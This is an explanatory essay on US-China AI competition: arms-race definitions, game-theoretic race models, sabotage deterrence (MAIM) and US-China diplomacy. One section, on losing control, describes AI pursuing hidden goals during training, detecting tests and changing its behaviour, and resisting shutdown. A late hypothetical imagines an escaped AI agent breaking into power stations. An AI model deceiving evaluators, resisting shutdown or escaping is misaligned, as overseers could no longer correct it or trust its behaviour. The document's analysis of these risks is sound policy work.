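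Countries could share the cost of developing advanced AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. But Airbus took from 1970 to 2003 to deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing, and an AI race that lasted only a few years would end long before a joint project that slow could catch up.

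Open-weight models offer a cheaper way to stay only a few months behind the leading models. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* describes how American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access instead. A country that relies on open-weight models therefore depends largely on Beijing continuing to let Chinese companies release new ones.

Some countries already make things that the leaders in AI can't easily replace. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes most high-bandwidth memory. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* accepts that these countries could delay a superpower's AI programme, but expects the superpower to build its own supply chain in "a handful of years". If AI advanced as fast as it does in the paper's model, even a two-year delay could decide the race. This leverage would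 be hard to use against Washington. ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, and the Netherlands has so far restricted sales to China under American pressure.

Forethought recommends strengthening this kind of position with more factories, robots, batteries and chip production, because powerful AI will need all of them. It does not recommend that middle powers build their own frontier models. It also raises the idea of putting American data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that the United States would have something to lose if it broke a promise to share its AI. This would also put the host at risk, since a rival of the United States could attack them.

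Finally, middle powers could press for limits on AI together. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht discusses a plan from the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, under which these countries would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure if the United States refused. He sees no way that the United States would let other countries dictate its AI policy. Such a threat might also destroy the alliances that many of these countries depend on for their defence.

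Persuasion looks more promising, because a superpower may have its own reasons to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's self-interest, depending on factors such as how much the winner would gain and how uncertain the outcome is. It finds little political room for a moratorium at present, but some signs of change. Middle powers can influence how a superpower judges its interests by finding out how dangerous the systems are. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests leading American models, and von der Leyen wants Europe to work with its partners on evaluation, verification and early warning.

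## Is this an arms race?

Scholars call a build-up an arms race only if it is military and unusually fast, the states involved are rivals, and each is responding to the other. Politicians and journalists use the phrase more loosely, for almost any contest over AI, including contests for customers. The United States and China are plainly rivals. Whether they meet the other three conditions depends partly on whether one looks at their armed forces or at the whole AI industry.

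### How scholars define an arms race

The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War meets every test. In 1909 Britain ordered eight large battleships, mainly because it feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its programme. Battleships have no civilian use, naval spending rose quickly in both countries, and each government justified its ships by pointing to the other's.

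In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace gave figures for what counts as "unusually fast" growth in military spending, as Paul Scharre explains in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). States normally raise military spending by 4% or 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, they raise it by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20% to 25%. Wallace counted the increase as an arms race only if it came from military competition, not from domestic causes.

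Other scholars define an arms race differently. Paul Diehl looked for growth in military spending of 8% a year over three years. Colin Gray set no figure and counted better weapons as well as more of them.

### Richardson's model

The best-known model of how two countries' reactions drive their spending comes from the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War. Let x and y be the military spending of two countries:

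dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which that country's spending changes. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending. The numbers a and b measure how strongly cost holds back each country's spending, an effect that grows as the country spends more. The numbers g and h cover everything else that makes a country arm, such as an old grievance.

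Spending settles if ab is greater than kl, meaning the drag outweighs the reactions. Suppose a and b are both 0.7, and g and h are both 10. If k and l are both 0.5, then ab is 0.49, kl is 0.25, and both countries' spending settles at 50. At that level, reaction adds 25 a year, g adds 10 and drag takes away 35, so spending stays constant. If k and l are both 0.9 instead, kl is 0.81 and spending grows without limit. The table shows each country's spending if both start from zero.

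| Years | k = l = 0.5 | k = l = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 86 |
| 10 | 43 | 319 |
| 20 | 49 | 2,680 |

Spending can also grow rapidly when neither country reacts to the other. If k and l are zero, each country's spending settles at g/a, which is about 14. If g rises from 10 to 100, spending climbs to 143, almost three times the level where the two moderately reactive countries settled. So a steep rise in spending doesn't show that two countries are racing. One also has to know the cause, and for AI the obvious alternative to a race is commercial demand, which would be part of g.

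Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Governments can consider the consequences before they act, and they sometimes sign treaties.

### A weapon or a general technology

In 2018 the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a missile. The same kind of image recognition can label holiday photographs and search drone video, as in the Pentagon's Project Maven.

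He thought this would often make a military lead hard to keep. If companies make the important advances, armed forces everywhere can soon adopt them. But he acknowledged that the best military uses might need separate military research, or computing that only the richest states and companies could afford. In either case, the countries in the lead would gain more. The cost of frontier models has since made the second possibility more likely, although open-weight models still spread quickly.

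Like Ding, Horowitz thought that using a technology well matters more than inventing it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first wanted its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which changed naval warfare.

Heather Roff of Cambridge University objected to the label more strongly. She considered it inaccurate and potentially dangerous, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), which published her article. The Bulletin adds that AI is many technologies, and that most of their uses are probably not military.

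People who reject the "arms race" label don't necessarily want less competition. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) says it is a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty could count and cap. It sees AI competition as a contest over industrial inputs such as chip factories, computing and skilled people, and it thinks China would benefit if everyone else slowed down.

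States can build a general technology for war, so the comparison with electricity doesn't settle whether AI development is an arms race. Before 1914, France lent Russia money for railways that would carry Russian troops to the German border faster. Railways had plenty of civilian uses, but those lines were part of the military competition. The answer should therefore depend on what a state is building AI for. Autonomous combat drones and software for finding targets count as part of an arms race, but most AI investment doesn't, because it pays for services that companies sell to businesses and the public.

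### How fast the build-up is

Scharre concluded in 2021 that spending on military AI did not meet the test for an arms race. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, or about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1% and described the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition". The Pentagon's request for 2026 fits this estimate, with $13.4 billion for autonomous systems out of a total of roughly $1 trillion, or about 1.3%. Much of that $13.4 billion was for drones themselves.

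A small share can still grow quickly. The Pentagon's specific requests for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. These requests cover less than the $5 billion estimate does because there is no agreed definition of military AI. The table compares the growth in these requests with that of three larger sums, without adjusting for inflation.

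| Spending | Amount | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| China's official military budget | About $246 billion (2025) | 7.2% a year since 2022 |
| American defence request | About $1 trillion (2026) | 13% in one year |
| Pentagon requests for AI | $1.8 billion (2024) | 31% a year since 2021 |
| Investment by four American technology companies | $650 billion (2026) | About 60% in one year |

The Pentagon's AI requests grew faster than Wallace's 10% threshold, but he applied it to whole military budgets, and AI spending is too small to have much effect on those. To raise a $700 billion budget by 10% alone, AI spending would have had to grow from the $5 billion that Scharre cited to $75 billion in a single year.

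Total American defence spending comes closer to the threshold. But the requested 13% increase depended on one-off money from a separate law, and without it the request was about the same as the year before. China's official budget has grown faster than Wallace's normal rate but more slowly than either he or Diehl required for an arms race. That budget leaves out some military spending, so the true growth rate could be different.

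Figures for Chinese military AI spending are even less certain. CSET estimated in 2021 that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on it. The published contracts from 2023 and 2024 together add up to only a third of that annual amount, but they exclude secret work. Neither figure shows how fast spending is growing.

Based on the published figures, the two countries had not met Wallace's test by 2026. Gray's definition is easier to meet because it includes improvements in quality. Both armed forces are trying to improve their weapons with AI.

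### Whether each side is reacting to the other

Companies provide most of the money for AI, so whether this is an arms race depends largely on why they spend it. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, which created TikTok, planned to spend about $23 billion in 2026. The four American companies in the table plan to spend 16 times as much as ByteDance and Alibaba combined. They would hardly need such a large margin if their only aim were to stay ahead of China.

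CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* attributes the investment to the pursuit of profit and notes that the leading companies are not building weapons. These companies also compete with each other, so Microsoft would still face competition from Google if every Chinese laboratory closed. In Richardson's terms, the strongest reactions may be between companies in the same country.

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was a rough test of what drives American investment in AI. Investors thought its cheap methods might reduce demand for chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. The big American companies still kept increasing their investment, and several said they had more demand for cloud computing than they could meet. Fear of China may have contributed, but the unmet demand was a sufficient commercial reason to invest.

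Governments react to each other much more openly. Washington restricted chip exports because of China's progress, and Beijing put more state money into chipmaking and restricted exports of gallium, a metal used in some chips. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, to counter China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The PLA studied the Pentagon's plans for AI and now wants software that can find American submarines. The two armed forces therefore meet the test of reacting to each other, though Replicator cost only about $1 billion over two years.

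Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the competition better than "arms race". In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, even if neither spends much more. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked what the United States should do if its competitors let machines make decisions and the machines made them faster, "even if they're bad". Each side might hand over more decisions to keep up, and both could end up less able to control a war. Scharre compares this to predators and prey that both evolve to run faster, with neither gaining on the other.

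### The case for the label since 2025

Scharre wrote before ChatGPT, and the case for calling the competition an arms race has since become stronger. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the armed forces to put AI into a variety of systems. According to Lawfare, he said that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". In January 2026 President Trump called for a defence budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027, 50% more than the 2026 request. If Congress agreed and a large part of the increase went to autonomous weapons, American spending would easily pass Wallace's threshold. China's spending would also have to grow faster before the two countries met his definition.

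The evidence that there is no race has also weakened. In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum listed three signs that nobody was racing to AGI: governments invested little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many frontier models had open weights. Rendall and colleagues add that secrecy and technology controls are still looser than in the nuclear arms race, and they count US sales of H200 chips to China as another sign that there is no race.

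Since then, American companies have kept some of their strongest models private, Washington has restricted China's remote use of chips, and Beijing has drafted its own controls on AI exports. Commercial motives and safety worries explain part of this. Government investment in frontier AI is still small compared with what companies spend.

The strongest argument for calling this an arms race may be that the line between civilian and military AI is disappearing. A company can train a model to write software and find that it is also very good at breaking into computers. Rival governments then have reason to worry about the next training run, even if nobody ordered a weapon. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) anticipated this, predicting many overlapping AI arms races rather than one purely military contest.

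Under this argument, private investment matters more to military power, but companies still invest for the same reasons. The term "arms race" therefore fits parts of the competition between armed forces, at least on Gray's definition, but is a poor fit for the AI industry as a whole.

### Who built the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. In a 2026 book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he examined where the idea of such a race came from. He concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He was disputing the specific claim that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate, not the broader idea that the two countries compete.

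He and three co-authors gave more evidence in a paper that April, which one of them summarises in Transformer. They trace how American companies used the threat of China to ask for money or lighter regulation:

- In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. According to the New Yorker, one official later decided that this was a sales pitch.
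- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
- The defence suppliers Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022.
- In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

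They found little on the Chinese side to match the American story. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Like ChinaTalk's sceptic, they point out that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power in one place.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* similarly calls the race a critical asset for American AI companies, because it helps them win support from governments at home and abroad.

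This evidence is stronger on who gains from the story than on whether the story is false, because a company can have a selfish reason to repeat something true. The companies also draw opposite conclusions from the story, as Anthropic and Nvidia do about chip controls. That suggests companies adapt the story to their interests, but also makes it less likely that any single interest created it.

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of academic and policy writing, found that governments and policy commentators largely drive the "cold war" framing because they see AI's military uses as vital to national security. Transformer reports that several ideas became popular in Washington after ChatGPT appeared: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Lobbying may have spread these ideas, but some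 officials probably believed them for their own reasons.

Chinese leaders and officers have also used the language of rivalry without American prompting. By 2017, PLA strategists were writing about overtaking the United States, and in 2025 Xi told the Politburo to win superiority in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion is therefore persuasive about a Chinese race to superintelligence, but it would be wrong if applied to competition in general. It also rests on public evidence, which might not reveal a secret project.

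One of the paper's co-authors wrote the Transformer article, so it is not an independent check on the paper. The article discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded work at two institutions that the article says influenced Biden's policy. This funding is a reason for caution, although the article criticises ideas that the funder helped to spread.

### How a false label can do harm

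Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the danger of describing AI development as a race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, months after China published its 2017 plan. They chose the broader phrase "race for strategic advantage" because people were using the language of a race "sometimes in a military context, but also more broadly". Companies were competing for a small number of researchers, and governments were announcing that they wanted to lead. Calling all of this an arms race would have suggested that it was mainly about weapons.

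They also distinguish talk of a race from an actual race, since either could lead developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. A government that wrongly believes its rival is racing may speed up in response, which gives the rival a real reason to speed up too.

Something like this happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and Air Force officers said that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. Washington still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and Moscow spent the rest of the decade catching up. Belief in the gap helped build support for a larger American arsenal, though it was not the only cause of the buildup.

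Pressure to hurry can also be dangerous when there is no rival. Scharre describes how the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not competition with another country. Belief in an arms race would add to this pressure whether or not the belief was true, so Scharre advises governments not to claim that one exists.

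The label can also weaken people on the other side who want to be careful. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

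## What does belief in a decisive advantage lead rivals to do?

A government that believes the first country to build superintelligence will dominate everyone else has a reason to race, whether or not the belief is true. Its rivals can race too, seek an agreement or try to sabotage its programme. Their best response depends on how much they think they would gain by winning and lose by coming second.

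### A game with two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 6. If both race, each gets −2, because the race costs money and could end in war or an accident. If only one races, it wins. The table shows how a state's best choice changes with the payoffs for winning and losing.

| Winner gets | Loser gets | Best choice if the other holds back | Best choice if the other races |
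|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | Race (10 beats 6) | Race (−2 beats −10) |
| 4 | −10 | Hold back (6 beats 4) | Race (−2 beats −10) |
| 4 | 0 | Hold back (6 beats 4) | Hold back (0 beats −2) |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get −2, although each would get 6 if neither raced. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, says that people who argue "if we don't build it, China will" are describing this game, but it disputes that the game fits the AI race.

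The middle row shows a trust dilemma. Winning is worth less than mutual restraint, perhaps because the winner might lose control of its AI, so a state races only if it fears that the other will. With these numbers, it should hold back if it is more than 80% sure that the other will do the same. In the bottom row, losing does so little harm that a state should hold back even if it knows the other is racing.

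Belief in a decisive strategic advantage makes winning look better and losing look worse. It can therefore move two states from the bottom row to the top row even if the technology stays the same.

### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that have already decided to race and choose only how careful to be. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

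A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A government that expected the winner to dominate everyone would see a rival's success in roughly this way. The table applies the model's formulas with μ set to 1, so dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in skill.

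| Teams | Enmity (e) | Disaster risk if no team knows any team's skill | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Danger falls in every column when there is less enmity and rises when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about rivals' progress also increases the danger, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. Spying on a rival's progress could therefore make both countries less careful, though the researchers note that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

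*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country speeds up, each loses c because of the added risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up has a less than even chance, x, of finishing first.

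Speeding up alone is therefore worth an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, speeding up alone is worth an extra 2. Both countries will speed up if c is 1, but they can both hold back if c is 3 and each trusts the other.

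This model has no equivalent to the bottom row of the first table, because once one country speeds up, both suffer the full loss and the other has no reason to stay careful. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if a second racer added to the danger. In the example, a country should hold back even against a racing rival if racing too would raise the shared loss by more than 2.

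They also let the countries choose again each round until someone builds AGI. When the prize outweighs the danger, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI seems far away and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. An agreement would then be hardest to sustain just as AGI got close. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is somewhat more hopeful, finding that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

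We can't tell from these models which game the United States and China are in, because nobody knows the real payoffs. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which looks doubtful given how differently their governments talk about AGI.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone with a good reason to race has an even better reason not to. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They accept both assumptions and draw three conclusions:

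- **War becomes more likely.** A rival that understood what was coming would see the project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited.
- **Losing control becomes more likely and more harmful.** An AI able to defeat every army could also defeat its owner's. It would probably have improved so fast that methods for controlling it could not keep up.
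- **Democracy could end at home.** The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier.

A state could avoid war if its rival didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then the rival wouldn't be racing either. Secrecy would probably fail, because the project's electricity use, supply chains and movements of researchers would give it away. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Better security against spies gives a rival more reason to attack, because it can't steal the technology.

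Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma and that even imperfect verification could be enough to solve it. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will. The threshold was 80% in the earlier example, mainly because being left behind was much worse than mutual racing. A government that thinks it could survive a race but not a defeat will want much stronger evidence that its rival will hold back.

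In another of their examples, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%, and the chance that China will build one if America doesn't at 20%. Racing still makes sense if the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10% would reverse the decision. So would a 12% chance that the American project started an equally disastrous war, since the project's total risk would then be about 21%.

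The trap is therefore real for a government certain of both assumptions, but weaker for one that is unsure. A country might race to insure against a small chance of being dominated, while its rival doesn't take the idea seriously enough to attack. The threat to democracy may not deter a leader either, since one who expected to control the AI might welcome the extra power.

Verification also depends on inspectors being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI. Katzke and Futerman thought in 2024 that inspectors probably could, since such a project would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet be using its product. But companies now speed up AI research with the same kind of general models they sell to customers. Some contributors to the Perry World House volume doubt that traditional arms control suits AGI. One proposal is an "AI cartel" that would separate military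 from civilian uses.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to stop each other by force if they can't agree. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. They think a state would not bid for dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with missile strikes on data centres.

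*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states are already deterred from seeking AI dominance by the threat that rivals will sabotage their projects, because big data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. To make this deterrence more stable, the paper proposes that states agree on what would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities and let each other inspect them. States would also avoid hardening their projects against attack, much as the superpowers once limited missile defences to keep nuclear deterrence working.

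In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reply that nuclear deterrence has features this scheme lacks. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. A state can see missiles coming but might miss a hidden data centre or misjudge what the AI inside can do. Nuclear retaliation would almost certainly devastate the attacker, whereas a developer could rebuild a damaged data centre or move its training elsewhere.

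Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide that they would rather risk American dominance than a nuclear war. Washington could strengthen that fear by promising massive retaliation and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than badly coordinated sabotage.

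David Abecassis makes a different objection in *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt frontier AI development. The scheme requires a stage of AI progress that rivals can detect and stop before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. He argues that fully automated AI research might get from that stage to superintelligence in only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act.

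Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. "Halting one's AI development would entail essentially the same costs" as being sabotaged, they write, since a state loses its programme either way. If sabotage works 70% of the time, a state that keeps going still has a 30% chance of success, while one that gives in has none. They also worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and call the threat "unilateral and coercive".

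In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to these critics that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defence. They argue that sabotage doesn't have to be traceable, because a developer that expects to lose its data centre has a reason to hold back, whoever the saboteur is. A state that carried on would, they say, have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. They add that in most forecasts automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that poor intelligence-gathering would make any AI race dangerous, with or without their scheme.

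Their clearest red line is a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. They add that a red line can work without being exact, since no rival has shut down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond. The example also supports the other side's case, because if a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid from cyberattacks, it might protect American data centres from sabotage too.

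METR's study of Anthropic suggests that the red line would be hard to detect. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate how much faster the company's models were improving, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually have much less access. The shift from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them also seems to be gradual, which is the problem Wildeford and Delaney described.

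Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that threatened sabotage has another difficulty, because AI projects would need security good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let rival governments in. They rate the risk of war under this approach as high, the same as under an American national project to win the race, but they think the risk of losing control would be lower because AI would advance more slowly. Both work at MIRI and prefer an international halt.

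### Would anyone attack first?

The extreme form of sabotage is a preventive attack, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their scheme to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964 and decided against it, although China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons either.

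Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that appears harmless, and cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND working paper on preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might take the risk if its rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

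Whether to attack depends heavily on how likely a government thinks it is to be dominated. Suppose it believes an attack would halve that chance but carry a 15% risk of nuclear war, which it considers as bad as being dominated. If it puts its chance of being dominated at 20%, attacking would raise its total risk of either outcome to about 24%, but if it starts from 60%, attacking would cut the total to about 40%.

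Countries that are far behind could be the most dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the leader's AI. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which runners-up regularly started direct military conflicts, though players in such a game already know the technology is supposed to be decisive. Taiwan adds to the risk because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

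### Losing control of the winner

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues set out three risks the United States would face in a race: it could lose, it could provoke a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. They think the last could be far worse, because it could end in human extinction.

Developers train AI by rewarding its behaviour, which doesn't show them why it behaves that way. A system may behave well in training while pursuing an unintended goal, then act differently once people rely on it. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no risk of being switched off, so a superintelligence could resist control even if it had no hostility towards people. People disagree about how likely this is, but in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% put the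 chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more.

A race makes AI development more dangerous by taking time and money away from safety research and encouraging secrecy. It also gives the least careful developer more influence over the outcome. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind.

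Aschenbrenner uses this to argue for staying ahead. A country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it by slowing down to make its AI safe, which would be too risky in a close race. Amodei's plan to pace the frontier uses similar reasoning. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this argument some support, because when all the teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead. With enmity at 1, increasing the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the chance of a safe result from 30% to 60%.

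The model leaves out what a rival might do about a large lead. Rendall and colleagues object to Aschenbrenner's assumption that China would not attack before the United States finished, and would then accept American terms or be easy to disarm. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States. And the lead improves safety only if the government wants to use it for that purpose. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does, and the president has since rejected Amodei's slowdown.

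They suggest sharing safety research instead, since no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would help if countries were going to race anyway. But in RAND's model, making fast development safer lowers c, which can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, two countries that would have held back when c was 3 would both speed up if shared research cut it to 1.

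In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose preparing for AGI without trying to win the race or slow it down. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. In the two-state game, this would make losing less harmful and so reduce the fear that drives states to race.

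### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Diplomacy between the United States and China has so far dealt with narrower problems. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

Trump and Xi's September summit in Washington produced an agreement on an AI safety hotline but no limit on AI development. In Shenzhen in November, Xi called for cooperation on safety, but Trump still resisted regulation.

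A hotline could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese power stations, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But a hotline can't show either government whether the other is racing. That would take inspections or some other way to check what happens in data centres, and Trump has said he doesn't want to open American AI up to China.
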